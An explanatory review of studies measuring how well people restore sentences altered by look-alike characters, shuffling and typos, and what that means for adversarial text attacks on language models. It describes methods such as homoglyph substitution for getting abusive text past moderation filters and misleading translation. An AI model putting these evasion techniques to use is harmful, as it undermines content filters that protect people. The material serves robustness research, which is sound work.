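# How well people recover English sentences from look-alike character changes, and what that shows about text attacks

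## Look-alike characters and how a sentence is perturbed with them

A visual perturbation of a text replaces some of its characters with others that look similar. The sentence "The meeting starts at noon." might come out like this:

> Thê mêeting stârtŝ at nôôn.

A person reads the second version almost as easily as the first, but a program that flags insults or sorts messages by topic may fail to recognise four of the five words. Internet users exploited this difference long before researchers studied it, writing "n00b" for "noob" or putting symbols into swear words to get them past a filter.

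Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built a program called VIPER, short for "visual perturber", that makes such replacements at random. The language software they tested did much worse on the altered text, while people who tried to restore the original sentences got most of the characters right. Findings about readers matter because a message nobody can read is of little use to an attacker. The conclusions such a finding supports depend on what the attacker needs from the reader and exactly how the program changed the sentence.

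### Why the definition of an attack mentions people

An adversarial text attack changes a text to make a model fail while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader. The meaning has to stay the same because the human reading determines the right answer. For example, deleting the insult from an abusive comment may get it past a filter, but the filter has made no mistake, because the comment is no longer abusive. The filter is wrong only if readers still see the insult.

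Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, give the more practical reason that hate speech fails to convey its message if readers do not perceive it as hateful, whether or not a filter catches it.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful attack formally. Let F be the model, x the original text and x_adv the altered one. An attack succeeds if it meets a goal condition G(F, x_adv), for instance that the model assigns a wrong label, and every constraint C₁(x, x_adv), C₂(x, x_adv) and so on. The goal condition concerns only the model, so requirements about human readers are constraints, such as that the meaning survive or that the text not look modified. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker's purpose.

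Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example without reference to people, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it started as a normal input. They consider the human audience separately, when they describe each attacker's situation, because some attackers may have to hide every trace of a change while others may not care who sees it.

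### Same shape, different number

An accent can disrupt a language model because computers store each character as a number, its code point, which carries no information about the character's shape. In Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers, the Latin "a" is 97, "á" is 225 and the Cyrillic "а" is 1072. In most fonts, readers cannot tell the Latin letter from the Cyrillic one, and they see "á" as an "a" with a mark on it, but software treats the three as different inputs. A model has to learn any resemblance between them from its training data, or from pictures of the characters if its builders supply them.

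The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are homoglyphs, characters that look identical or nearly identical but have different codes. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) asked Google Translate to translate "paypal" into Russian, and it correctly returned "PayPal". When they replaced the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic one, it returned "папа", Russian for "father". They also describe an older trick that fooled people rather than computers. In July 2000, fraudsters collected people's passwords using the address paypaI.com, which has a capital "I" in place of the small "l" in the real address.

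"Nearly identical" is a loose description of homoglyphs. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes how to alter course problems so that chatbots misread them and people do not, but one of its candidate homoglyphs for the digit "7" looks quite unlike a 7. The paper also reports that popular chatbots read many homoglyphs correctly, so the choice of character affects both whether people can read the text and whether chatbots misread it.

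The amount of replacement matters too. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a fine-tuned model lost 57% of its right answers when every letter with a Cyrillic look-alike was replaced, compared with 5.7% at ten percent replacement. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that large language models keep much of their comprehension even when words are split into nearly single-character pieces.

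### Legible, imperceptible, not suspicious

When researchers write that an attack leaves the human reading intact, they may be using any of three easily confused standards.

The weakest requirement is legibility, which means that a person can work out the original text from the perturbed version. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, ask whether a literate person can decipher the altered words. A change can be noticeable and still pass this test. Seth and colleagues point out that readers can see most text perturbations, whereas researchers who attack image classifiers have an established notion of a change too small to see.

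Boucher and colleagues count a change as imperceptible if a program that follows the Unicode rules draws the altered text exactly as it draws the original, or if the visible difference is so subtle that an average reader using common fonts would miss it. Characters with no visible form, such as the zero-width joiner, can meet the first condition. A Cyrillic "а" in an English word is imperceptible in most fonts, but scattered circumflexes are not.

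A text is suspicious if it looks tampered with to a reader who has never seen the original. In an example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" in a review that begins "Skip the film" flipped a model's classification from negative to positive. Anyone who compares the two versions will spot the extra letter, but a reader who sees only the altered review has little reason to suspect anything. Morris and colleagues add that suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper.

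The sentence "Thê mêeting stârtŝ at nôôn." is legible, since anyone who reads English can restore it, but it fails both of the other standards. The circumflexes are easy to see, and because English writers do not put one on the "s" of "starts", the sentence looks tampered with even without a clean copy for comparison.

That failure may not matter to the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to get past an automatic copyright check. The viewers can see the cropping but put up with it.

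### How VIPER alters a sentence

VIPER's two settings are the perturbation level p, a probability between 0 and 1, and a source of look-alikes, which Eger and colleagues call a character embedding space. For each character, this space supplies the neighbours that may replace it.

VIPER goes through the text character by character and replaces each one with probability p, independently of the others. It picks each substitute from up to 20 neighbours. Suppose p is 0.4 and the word is "house". VIPER draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each letter and replaces the letter if the number is below 0.4. If the draws are 0.71, 0.12, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.90, only the "o" and the "s" change. With accented substitutes, the result could be "hôuŝe".

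None of this requires knowledge of the model under attack. It also means that VIPER is as likely to perturb "the" as an insult of the same length. Eger and colleagues considered perturbing only the important words but decided against it, because different tasks depend on different words and the attacker would need to know which.

What comes out depends heavily on where the neighbours come from, and Eger and colleagues built three sources.

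**ICES** represents each character as a 24 by 24 pixel image, with the rows laid end to end to form a vector of 576 brightness values from 0 to 255. The similarity of two characters is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and a character's nearest neighbours are those with the highest values. The comparison is based only on appearance, not on what a character stands for, so "Λ" is a neighbour of "A", and an "h" can become a "b", which may suggest a different word. A shrunken or mirrored copy of a letter scores as dissimilar because it covers different pixels, although a person would see the likeness at once. Seth and colleagues later replaced raw pixels with the internal representations of a text-recognition model, partly to catch pairs such as "O" and "°".

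**DCES** finds a character's neighbours by comparing the official descriptions of Unicode characters. It selects all characters whose descriptions refer to the same letter in the same case, so the neighbours of "a" (LATIN SMALL LETTER A) include "à" (LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE). This mostly yields recognisable variants of the letter, but the Cyrillic small letter I ("и") is also a neighbour of "i" because of its name, although it looks more like a reversed "n". On average, only four or five of a character's 20 neighbours in DCES are also among its 20 in ICES.

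For **ECES**, Eger and colleagues compared no characters and instead chose by hand one accented form for each of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters. The mark sits above or below the letter, so "c" always becomes "ĉ". They meant this to be the case that disturbs people least, though they noted that Cyrillic homoglyphs would have been even easier to read.

Of these sources, only ICES alters digits and punctuation. It has neighbours for them because a program can draw a picture of a "7" or a comma just as it can of a letter. DCES and ECES list neighbours for letters only, so they leave everything else unchanged however high p is. In one published example, DCES at p = 0.8 mangled most of the words in a sentence about a stock that finished "1 1/4 lower at 26 1/4" but left the fractions intact. ICES at p = 0.6 altered digits in another sentence, about 3,000 workers and 4,320 cars. An altered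 digit is hard for a reader to recover, because the sentence would make just as much sense with a different number.

Eger and colleagues write that a neighbour's chance of selection is proportional to its distance from the original character. Taken literally, that would favour the least similar of the 20 neighbours, so presumably they meant the opposite. Which they meant makes no difference for DCES and ECES, where all of a letter's neighbours count as equally distant, but it could make ICES text easier or harder to read. They also restricted VIPER to the first 30,000 Unicode characters. Unicode 18.0, published in September 2026, has 172,848 characters (Unicode, 2026), so an attacker today has more to choose from.

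Later implementations of VIPER may behave differently. The version in OpenAttack, a library of text attacks, uses ECES and p = 0.3 by default. It generates up to 120 random versions of a sentence and returns the first one that fools the model. Because of this selection, the returned sentences may well contain more changes than expected from p alone.

### What a perturbation level means for words

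The setting p is a rate per character, but people mostly read words. VIPER perturbs each letter independently, so a word of n letters stays unchanged with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a five-letter word, this is 33% at p = 0.2, 8% at p = 0.4 and 0.03% at p = 0.8.

| p | Letters replaced in a five-letter word, on average | Three-letter word untouched | Five-letter word untouched | Ten-letter word untouched |
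|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 22% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

Even p = 0.2 puts at least one look-alike character into about two out of three five-letter words. Short words are more likely to stay intact, but many of them are words like "the" and "for" that a reader could guess anyway. At p = 0.8, about a third of five-letter words keep none of their original letters (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

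The scale has stayed in use longer than the program. *See the Text* (2025), a study of models that take in text as images, swaps letters for similar-looking ones at p = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. But p sets only how many characters change, not how different the new ones look, so its value means little without the source of the replacements. A high p with Cyrillic homoglyphs might produce a sentence that no reader notices anything odd about, while a low p with ICES might turn one word into another. Seth and colleagues control the two separately, with one setting for the fraction of letters to replace and another for how far down the list of neighbours to go.

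### Edit distance

Researchers score a reader's attempt at restoring a sentence by its edit distance from the original, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Comparing the two texts position by position would overcount mistakes, since a single missing letter near the start would shift everything after it and make the rest look wrong. The edit distance from "form" to "farms" is 2, with one substitution ("o" to "a") and one insertion (the "s"). Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text makes scores for short and long sentences comparable. In this example the longer text has five characters, so the score is 0.4.

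The noon sentence has 27 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Its perturbed version differs in six of them, so the distance is 6, or 22% of the length. If a reader types "The meeting stars at noon.", the distance from the original sentence is 1, or just under 4%.

Morris and colleagues list a maximum edit distance between the original and altered text among the constraints that an attacker might accept. Edit distance is a crude measure of how different two texts look to a person. Replacing "a" with an indistinguishable Cyrillic "а" counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with "%". It is also a crude measure of how serious a reader's mistakes are, since typing 3,080 for 3,000 counts as one edit, the same as leaving a letter out of "workers".

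## The 2019 experiment: six annotators restore perturbed sentences

Eger and colleagues built VIPER mainly to test language models, but they also needed human results to compare with the machines' results. They recruited six annotators, all university staff or students with native or near-native English. The annotators saw one sentence at a time and typed what they thought the original had been.

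The sentences were newswire text, from a collection that the team also used to test its models. One of them reads:

> The shutdown affects 3,000 workers and will cut output by about 4 ...

The space before the full stop belongs to the data set, which separates punctuation from words so that programs can treat each mark as a unit of its own. With accented substitutes and p = 0.8, the sentence might come out like this:

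> Ťhê ŝĥûťďôŵñ âḟfêĉťŝ 3,000 ŵôŕkêŕŝ ânď ŵîĺl ĉûť ôûtṗûť bŷ âbôûť 4,320 ĉarŝ .

The experiment had eleven conditions. One used clean text. Eight used substitutes from ICES (similar pixel images) or DCES (similar Unicode descriptions), each at p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The other two used ECES, the hand-picked accents, at p = 0.4 and 0.8.

Each condition had between 60 and 120 sentences, and no annotator restored more than 20 from any one condition, which kept a single unusually good or careless reader from dominating a result. With this limit, a condition with 120 sentences needed all six annotators, while one with 60 could be done by three. Across the whole experiment, annotators restored between 660 and 1,320 sentences, an average of 110 to 220 each.

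### Why restore the sentence instead of labelling it?

Eger and colleagues asked people to recover sentences because a task like part-of-speech tagging would have required trained annotators. Most readers cannot reliably identify participles, so a wrong label would not show that the accents had confused them. Giving people the same tasks would have allowed the most direct comparison with the models, which marked each word's part of speech, grouped words into phrases, worked out pronunciations and detected abusive comments.

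That reason is weaker for abusive comments, since people can recognise an insult without linguistic training. But people disagree about what counts as abusive even when the text is clean. If a reader labelled a perturbed comment as harmless, it would be unclear whether they had misread it or had read it correctly and not found it abusive. Restoring a sentence avoids this problem because there is one right answer, and a program can score it.

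Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, also argue for restoration because it is harder than classification. A classifier may infer the correct label even when part of the input is missing, and people can too. Someone who could make out only "shutdown", "workers" and "output" would file the sentence above under business news, which would count as a success in a labelling test.

An annotator who restores a sentence exactly could judge it just as they would have judged the original. An imperfect restoration is harder to interpret, because the annotator may have lost only a comma, or may have lost the one word that made the comment an insult.

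Accurate typing also doesn't prove understanding. In a study described in *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery*, eight secretaries copied part of an English software manual with its list numbering removed. Most said afterwards that it had been hard to make any sense of the text, but one of the eight copied it without an error. Someone restoring ECES text could likewise work letter by letter, turning each "ê" into "e", without following the sentence. A fluent reader seems unlikely to work this way, but the score would be the same either way.

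### How the error rate works

Eger and colleagues scored each restoration by its edit distance from the original, adjusted for length:

> error rate = edit distance(typed, original) ÷ max(length of typed, length of original)

They averaged this over the sentences and annotators in a condition. An exact restoration scores 0, and an annotator who types nothing scores 1, or 100%. Dividing by the longer text keeps the rate from going above 100%. If someone typed 50 characters for a 10-character original, the edit distance would be at least 40, and dividing by the original's length would give an error rate of at least 400%.

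Copying a perturbed sentence unchanged gives a baseline for judging error rates. The accented version of the shutdown sentence differs from the original in 42 of its 76 characters, so an annotator who copied it exactly, accents included, would have an error rate of 42/76, or 55%.

The average weights every sentence equally, whatever its length, so one wrong character in a 20-character sentence counts as much as ten in a 200-character sentence. An error rate of 7% therefore means only approximately that 7% of all characters were wrong.

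The same average can also come from very different outcomes. Annotators could average 7% by making a few small slips in every sentence, or by leaving one sentence in fourteen blank and restoring the other thirteen perfectly. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter might be happy with either result, but someone sending a single important message would want to know which it was.

### What the annotators recovered

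Eger and colleagues chart the error rates. Even at the highest level, p = 0.8, the annotators recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, whichever source the substitutes came from.

An error rate of 7% is low given how much of the text had changed. In a passage of 100 characters, it amounts to about seven edits, while p = 0.8 would replace about 80 characters if every character were eligible. Even if all seven edits came from misread replacements, the annotators would have recovered about 91% of the replaced characters. Some of the edits were presumably ordinary typing mistakes, which would make the true share recovered higher.

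The 9% figure is slightly too low, because not every character is eligible for replacement. DCES and ECES replace only letters, which make up 52 of the shutdown sentence's 76 characters, so at p = 0.8 they would change about 42. A 7% error rate on this sentence is a little over five edits, which could be up to 13% of the replaced letters. If ICES changes everything except the spaces, it would replace about 50 characters, and the limit would be about 11%. On any of these calculations, the annotators correctly read the great majority of the replaced characters.

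How easily people could restore the text depended on the source of the substitutes. People found ECES text much easier than DCES text, although the models did about equally badly on both. They found ICES text harder still.

One reason is that ICES sometimes substitutes a different letter, so the reader has to notice that the letter is wrong.

The other reason is that only ICES alters digits, which a reader cannot guess from the rest of the sentence. At p = 0.8, a four-digit number has a 0.2⁴ chance of staying intact, or about one in 600. ICES would replace, on average, between six and seven of the eight digits in the shutdown sentence. If an annotator got half of those wrong and everything else right, the error rate would be about 4%. So in sentences with many digits, the digits alone might account for much of the difference between ICES and DCES.

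The good results for DCES may not hold for every kind of text, since Seth and colleagues later found heavily perturbed DCES text very hard to read.

### Mistakes on clean text

People make mistakes even when they copy an undisguised sentence, and the clean condition measures these errors. The annotators restored only 72.5% of the clean sentences exactly, compared with 75% of the ECES sentences.

Exact recovery was 2.5 percentage points higher with the accents, but that difference is far too small to show that they made the sentences easier to copy. No condition had more than 120 sentences, so the difference amounts to at most three sentences. For a share of 72.5% from 120 sentences, the 95% margin of error is roughly 8 points either way, and it would be wider with fewer sentences. The experiment found no evidence that ECES reduces exact recovery, but it could easily have missed a small reduction.

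Eger and colleagues attribute the mistakes to quotation marks. The data set follows an old convention that writes an opening quotation mark as two backticks and a closing one as two apostrophes. If an annotator understands the sentence perfectly but types ordinary double quotation marks, each mark counts as two edits, a substitution and a deletion. A single quoted phrase therefore adds four edits. In a 76-character sentence, that is an error rate of 5.3%, close to the worst average in the experiment.

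The spaces before punctuation could have the same effect. Leaving out the space before the full stop in the shutdown sentence adds 1.3% to its error rate. These would be differences in typing conventions rather than misreadings, and the researchers could have removed most of them by converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them.

Such slips lower exact recovery more than they raise the error rate. If 27.5% of the clean sentences contained one wrong character each and every sentence were 100 characters long, the average error rate would be under 0.3%. A report could therefore describe the same performance as "more than a quarter of the sentences wrong" or "99.7% of the characters right", and a reader who sees only one of these figures may misjudge how well people did.

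The error rate picks up these slips because it uses the same formula that researchers use to measure how accurately people type with keyboards and other ways of entering text. The text in those experiments is clean and easy to read, so any error is a typing error. In a recovery task, the formula counts misreadings and mistypings together without separating them.

A clean condition lets us roughly separate typing errors from errors caused by the look-alike characters. For example, if the error rate were 1% on clean text and 7% on perturbed text (made-up numbers), about 6 points would be due to the perturbation. This assumes that people type equally well in both cases, but they might type more carefully when the text is strange, or be so busy deciphering it that they overlook their own typos.

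Copy errors also vary widely between people. One of the eight secretaries made no mistakes, while another made 39 in the same text. The eight took between 16 and 41 minutes. Keller and colleagues also found that crowdworkers made "quite a few copying mistakes" on unaltered sentences. With only six annotators, one bad typist can skew the average. If five people have an error rate of 1% and the sixth has 7%, the average is 2%, twice the typical rate.

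### Two edits and two wrong facts

The error rate treats every character as equally important. Suppose ICES has altered the figures in the shutdown sentence, and an annotator restores it as "The shutdown affects 3,080 workers and will cut output by about 4,370 cars ." Both figures are wrong, but correcting them takes only two edits, so the error rate is 2/76, or 2.6%.

Other restorations of the same sentence would score as follows:

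| What the annotator gets wrong | Edits | Error rate | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3,080" and "4,370" for the two figures | 2 | 2.6% | Both figures are wrong |
| "showdown" for "shutdown" | 2 | 2.6% | A closure becomes a confrontation |
| "afects" for "affects", "ouput" for "output" | 2 | 2.6% | None |
| No space before the full stop | 1 | 1.3% | None |

So the 93% result does not show how often people got the message right. They understood nearly everything if the remaining 7% is mostly typos and quotation marks, but if it consists of wrong numbers and names, they may have misunderstood many of the sentences while getting almost all of the letters right. The higher error rate for ICES suggests that they got at least some numbers or names wrong.

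How much this matters depends on the message. An insult usually still works with a wrong digit, but a fraudulent invoice or a message that gives a phone number does not. Counting errors in numbers, names and negations separately would help to check that an attack preserves the meaning, as would asking the annotators how many workers the shutdown affects. Keller and colleagues later supplemented the edit distance with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

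### How far the result generalises

The experiment's strengths include a clean condition, perturbation that increases in steps and a comparison of three sources of substitutes. The annotators also had to type out the sentence, so they could not just claim to have understood it. Although the paper was mainly about the behaviour of models, this is a more careful check on human readers than an assurance that the examples look readable.

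The experiment's main weakness is its choice of participants. All six were university people fluent in English, which makes them close to the best readers an attacker could hope for. Seth and colleagues list a reader's background knowledge among the factors that determine legibility. A person with limited English has fewer words to guess from and might not know which of the marks in "ôûtṗûť" belong there. The experiment doesn't measure how quickly performance falls among less skilled readers. Measuring that would require a more varied group of readers, not more sentences from the same six people.

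The annotators may also have improved with practice. ECES always turns a given letter into the same accented form, so anyone who has restored a few such sentences has seen most of the common substitutes several times. Someone who reads a perturbed comment online usually hasn't had this practice. Practice probably makes little difference for ECES, because the letters are easy to recognise anyway, but it could matter more for the stranger characters that ICES and DCES produce.

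The effects of using newswire text are harder to predict. Professional journalists write in complete sentences with standard spelling, which helps a reader a lot in guessing a damaged word. Abusive comments, where people really do use these tricks, are often short and full of slang. If the original says "u" for "you", a helpful annotator may correct it, which would count as two edits. But news is also full of company names and figures that are hard to guess, while common insults are few and well known to most readers. People might therefore do better or worse on abusive comments than on news. The experiment doesn't show which, even though Eger and colleagues had a collection of such comments and tested their models on it.

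Eger and colleagues also did not measure how long the annotators took, so someone who reads a perturbed sentence at a glance gets the same score as someone who puzzles over it for two minutes. People scrolling through comments, unlike annotators, have not agreed to make that effort and may skip anything that requires it. At p = 0.8 this could matter more than errors in recovery, because most readers may skip a text even if they could recover almost all of it.

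In their abstract, Eger and colleagues describe people as "very robust" to visual perturbations. Two years later, Keller and colleagues, including Eger, called people "seemingly very robust" to them. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The experiment gives good evidence that fluent readers who are willing to try can restore most of the letters in a heavily perturbed news sentence. It gives much less evidence about ordinary readers, speed or meaning.

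The experiment provides no evidence about whether people notice the changes. Nobody asked the annotators whether a sentence looked odd, and asking would have been little use, because the task of restoring the original already implied that somebody had changed it. The ECES condition shows that people can recover a sentence even when the changes are easy to notice. Its accents were conspicuous, but the annotators restored the exact original about as often as they did for clean sentences.

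## Crowdworkers restoring nine kinds of damaged sentence (2021)

Besides using look-alike characters, people disguise words by leaving out vowels, running words together or spelling by ear, and most readers cope. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) collected ten such alterations into Zéroe, a benchmark of attacks for testing language models. They wanted to include as many attacks as possible "under the constraint that humans are robust to them", but relied on earlier research and tricks that internet users already play rather than testing people.

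Applied to the noon sentence, the ten attacks could give these results:

| Attack | What it does | Possible result | Why people might cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Shuffles the letters between the first and the last | The mteenig sttras at noon. | Reading research suggests they can |
| Full shuffle | Shuffles all the letters | hTe teginme rtasst ta onno. | Eger and Benz did not expect them to |
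| Intruders | Inserts a symbol, the same one throughout a word | The me/et/ing st#ar#ts at no:on. | Social media users do this to avoid censorship |
| Disemvowelling | Removes the vowels from longer words | The mtng strts at nn. | It is common in text messages |
| Truncation | Cuts off the last letter | The meetin start at noo. | Word endings are easy to predict |
| Segmentation | Joins neighbouring words | Themeeting startsat noon. | People learn to split up unbroken input as infants |
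| Keyboard typos | Swaps a letter for one on a nearby key | The meetimg starrs at noin. | It resembles ordinary mistyping |
| Natural typos | Inserts misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history | The meating strats at noon. | People made these errors themselves |
| Phonetic | Respells words by their sound | The meeting startz at nune. | It is common as a mistake and as wordplay |
| Visual | Inserts look-alike characters | Thê mêeting stârtŝ at nôôn. | People recognise similar shapes easily |

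Eger and Benz included full shuffling only for completeness, and they later called it unrealistic because people would not be able to read the result either. But at the highest level, it damaged the performance of RoBERTa, the language model they tested, more than any other attack except the visual one and the intruders. If attacks were judged without considering whether people can read the result, full shuffling would look like one of the best in the catalogue.

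Some of the other reasons are weaker than they look. Infants learn to split up speech, not print. Also, an accent leaves the letter visible, while removing vowels can destroy information that readers can't recover. "Noon" and "nine" both become "nn", so readers can't tell from the disemvowelled sentence when the meeting starts.

The perturbation level p also works differently in Zéroe than in VIPER, where it is the chance of replacing each character. In Zéroe, p is the share of words to attack and, for some attacks, also the chance of changing each character within those words. At p = 0.3, Zéroe's visual attack therefore changes about 9% of the letters (0.3 × 0.3), while truncation removes one letter from up to 30% of the words. Eger and Benz warn that the attacks are not directly comparable, so people may do better on one attack than on another at the same p because it did less damage.

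### Twenty-seven paid workers

A year later, Keller and colleagues tested people on attacks from the catalogue. They recruited 27 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Twenty of the workers were native English speakers.

The sentences came from STS-B, a collection for testing how well programs judge similarity in meaning. It contains captions, news and forum posts, and many of its sentences are short, such as "Two large dogs running in some grass." Keller and colleagues drew 40 sentences at random for each of nine attack conditions and added 40 clean ones. Four people restored each sentence, for a total of 1,600 restorations.

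The researchers divided these at random into 27 sets of about 60, one for each worker, with no sentence repeated within a set. Each worker saw on average about six sentences from each condition, too few to get much practice with any one kind of damage. Before starting, all workers saw three examples of correct restorations.

Each worker received $3 plus a bonus of up to $1 that depended on their score. The bonus averaged 56 cents and the task took an average of 43.9 minutes, so workers earned about $4.90 an hour. Although the bonus rewarded accuracy, workers could raise their hourly pay by finishing quickly because the $3 was fixed.

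The workers averaged about 44 seconds per sentence. Typing a ten-word sentence at 40 words a minute takes 15 seconds, so they probably spent much of their time deciphering, although the total may also include pauses. The average covers both clean and damaged sentences, so it doesn't show how much longer the damaged ones took.

### Which nine conditions?

Keller and colleagues built 19 scenarios and tested people on nine of them, so the nine conditions are not simply nine of the ten attacks in the catalogue. The 19 included each attack by itself at p = 0.3, phonetic spelling at five levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and several combinations that damage a sentence twice. For the visual attack, they used VIPER's DCES, which finds substitutes by their Unicode descriptions. Zéroe's own visual attack and one version of the repair program they wanted to test both compare pictures of characters.

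The paper's text does not list all nine kinds of damage. It names full shuffling and phonetic spelling, and it includes one human restoration from a scenario that applies two randomly chosen attacks to each sentence at p = 0.6. It does not specify whether any of the nine used the visual attack alone.

Some workers almost certainly saw look-alike characters anyway, because two random picks from ten attacks would include the visual one in about eight of the 40 doubly damaged sentences. But those sentences also had other damage, and the written results contain nothing on look-alike characters alone. The study therefore can't be used to check the 2019 finding that people recover at least 93% of the characters.

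### Three ways to score a restoration

Keller and colleagues scored the restorations with three measures, all of which ignored capitalisation. The 2019 experiment also used two of them, exact recovery and edit distance, but here edit distance is the number of edits rather than a share of the sentence's length.

The third measure, MoverScore, estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. It uses BERT, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting its use in the sentence. MoverScore matches the words of one sentence to those of the other and calculates how far apart their numbers are.

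If the original is "Two large dogs running in some grass.", a worker who types "glass" for "grass" makes one edit but changes the meaning. Typing "big" for "large" takes four edits and hardly changes the meaning. The "glass" version therefore scores better on edit distance, though the "big" version should score better on MoverScore. Under exact recovery, both count as failures, as does a version with only "runing" for "running".

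MoverScore relies on BERT, which handles unfamiliar spellings poorly, so a typo may lower the score even though any reader would understand the sentence. A wrong digit may barely change the score, because numbers appear in similar contexts.

### Where the workers struggled

Keller and colleagues publish exact scores for the programs they tested, but they present the workers' results only in a chart and a brief description, without giving a human error rate for any condition. They do report that people had a hard time with full shuffling, as Eger and Benz had expected.

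The workers had trouble restoring the words damaged by full shuffling at p = 0.3, even though about seven words in ten should have been left intact.

Fully shuffled words are hard to restore partly because the shuffling removes information. If every letter can move, "stone", "notes" and "onset" can all become the same jumble, whereas a shuffle that keeps the first and last letters in place still tells them apart. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found a similar difference in versions of BERT, a language model, trained on shuffled text. It concluded that inner shuffling preserves most of the information, while full shuffling loses some of it.

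People did better with phonetic spelling, where they beat the repair program. They can presumably sound out "nune" and hear "noon", even though half the letters are wrong. The program compares letters and has no information about pronunciation.

On clean sentences, the workers made slightly more mistakes than the program introduced. The scoring ignored capitalisation, so these mistakes must be of some other kind. Without published figures for the workers, readers can't subtract such copy errors from the results for the attacks.

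Native and non-native speakers did not differ significantly in edit distance (p = 0.85). This is weak evidence that fluency doesn't matter. With only seven non-native speakers, the comparison could have missed a considerable difference, and people who choose a paid English typing task probably know the language well.

The sample can also reveal only large differences between attacks. Each condition has 160 restorations, but the four attempts at each sentence are not independent, because a sentence that is hard for one person is likely to be hard for the others. If exact recovery in a condition were 50%, the 95% margin of error would be between 8 and 15 percentage points either way.

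### How BERT-Defense repairs a sentence

The human test was meant to compare people with the repair program, BERT-Defense. To restore a damaged word, the program combines how the word looks with what would make sense in its place.

Take "The meeting starts at noin." The program compares "noin" with the words and word fragments in BERT's vocabulary and gives a higher probability to those that need fewer edits. "Noon", "coin" and "join" are each one edit away, so spelling alone can't decide between them. The program then hides the word and has BERT estimate which words would fit after "The meeting starts at". It multiplies the two probabilities:

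> P(word | spelling, context) ∝ P(word | spelling) × P(word | context)

The program chooses "noon" because it scores well on both. It repeats this for the other words, so that a better guess at one word improves the context for its neighbours. If the text can be divided into words in several ways, the program uses another language model, GPT, to help choose the most plausible sentence.

Keller and colleagues tested two versions. The general one has no information about the attacks, while the specialised one has rules for several of them. Swapping look-alike characters counts as less than a full edit, as does adding vowels to a word that has none, and a perfect anagram of a dictionary word counts as a close match. These rules cut the average edit distance from 14.8 to 3.2 on full shuffling and from 5.0 to 2.3 on look-alike characters, but only from 8.8 to 7.6 on phonetic spelling at p = 0.3.

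Across the nine attack conditions, the general version did slightly worse than the workers, and the specialised version matched them on all three measures. The abstract describes the method as "on par with human crowd-workers", which is fair for the specialised version. However, its developers knew the attacks in advance and wrote rules for them, while the workers had only three examples. An anagram rule also gives a program an advantage over a person trying to unscramble "rtasst".

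Keller and colleagues removed one component of the program at a time and tested it on sentences that two random attacks had damaged at p = 0.3. Removing the edit distance did the most harm. Context helped less than one might expect because the words around a damaged word were often damaged too, which left BERT with too little information. Human readers face the same difficulty when a large share of the words is unreadable.

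### Fluent and wrong

One of the original sentences was:

> china gives us regulators access to audit records

After two random attacks at p = 0.6, it looked like this:

> hainc gcive us regulafors essacf to tufai rsxrdeo

The damage looks like a mix of full shuffling and keyboard typos. A worker restored the sentence as "hain gives us regulators escape to dubai suborder", while the general version of BERT-Defense produced "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over".

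Keller and colleagues call both results grammatically correct. The worker's last word doesn't quite fit grammatically, but "escape to dubai" reads like English. It is also closer to the damaged spelling than the correct words are. "Tufai" is two edits from "dubai" and four from "audit", and "essacf" is three edits from "escape" and six from "access". The worker's guess was sensible given the spelling, but it changed the meaning.

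By the 2019 formula, the worker's error rate is about 35%, or 17 edits in a sentence of 49 characters. The damaged sentence was 21 edits away from the original, so the worker's version is only four edits closer, mostly because the worker repaired "gives" and "regulators". It also loses the sentence's point, which is that American regulators can now see Chinese audit records.

A simple spellchecker left "rsxrdeo" unchanged, so readers could see that something had gone wrong, whereas a fluent but wrong restoration gives no such warning. This matters to an attacker who needs to get a message across, because a reader who is stuck may ask what it meant, but one who has settled on a plausible wrong reading has no reason to. Keller and colleagues say that people tended to fail in much the same way as the program, but do not report how often. The example comes from a heavily damaged sentence, and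 fluent mistakes may be rarer when only a few letters have accents.

### Comparison with the 2019 experiment

The crowdworker study tested more people on more kinds of damage, but mostly at lower perturbation levels.

| | 2019 experiment | 2021 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 6 university staff and students, all fluent | 27 crowdworkers, 20 of them native speakers |
| Text | Newswire | Captions, news and forum posts |
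| Damage | Look-alike characters | Several kinds, some in combination |
| Perturbation levels | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 for most single attacks, higher for some scenarios |
| Sentences per condition | 60 to 120 | 40, with four restorations of each |
| Payment for accuracy | None mentioned | Bonus of up to $1 |

The readers in the 2021 study are closer to the general public than those Eger and colleagues recruited, though people who do online tasks for money are hardly typical either. Their copying mistakes might be due to low pay and long sessions as much as to limited ability. Someone who earns a flat $3 has little reason to proofread, and the bonus for a single sentence could be only a cent or two.

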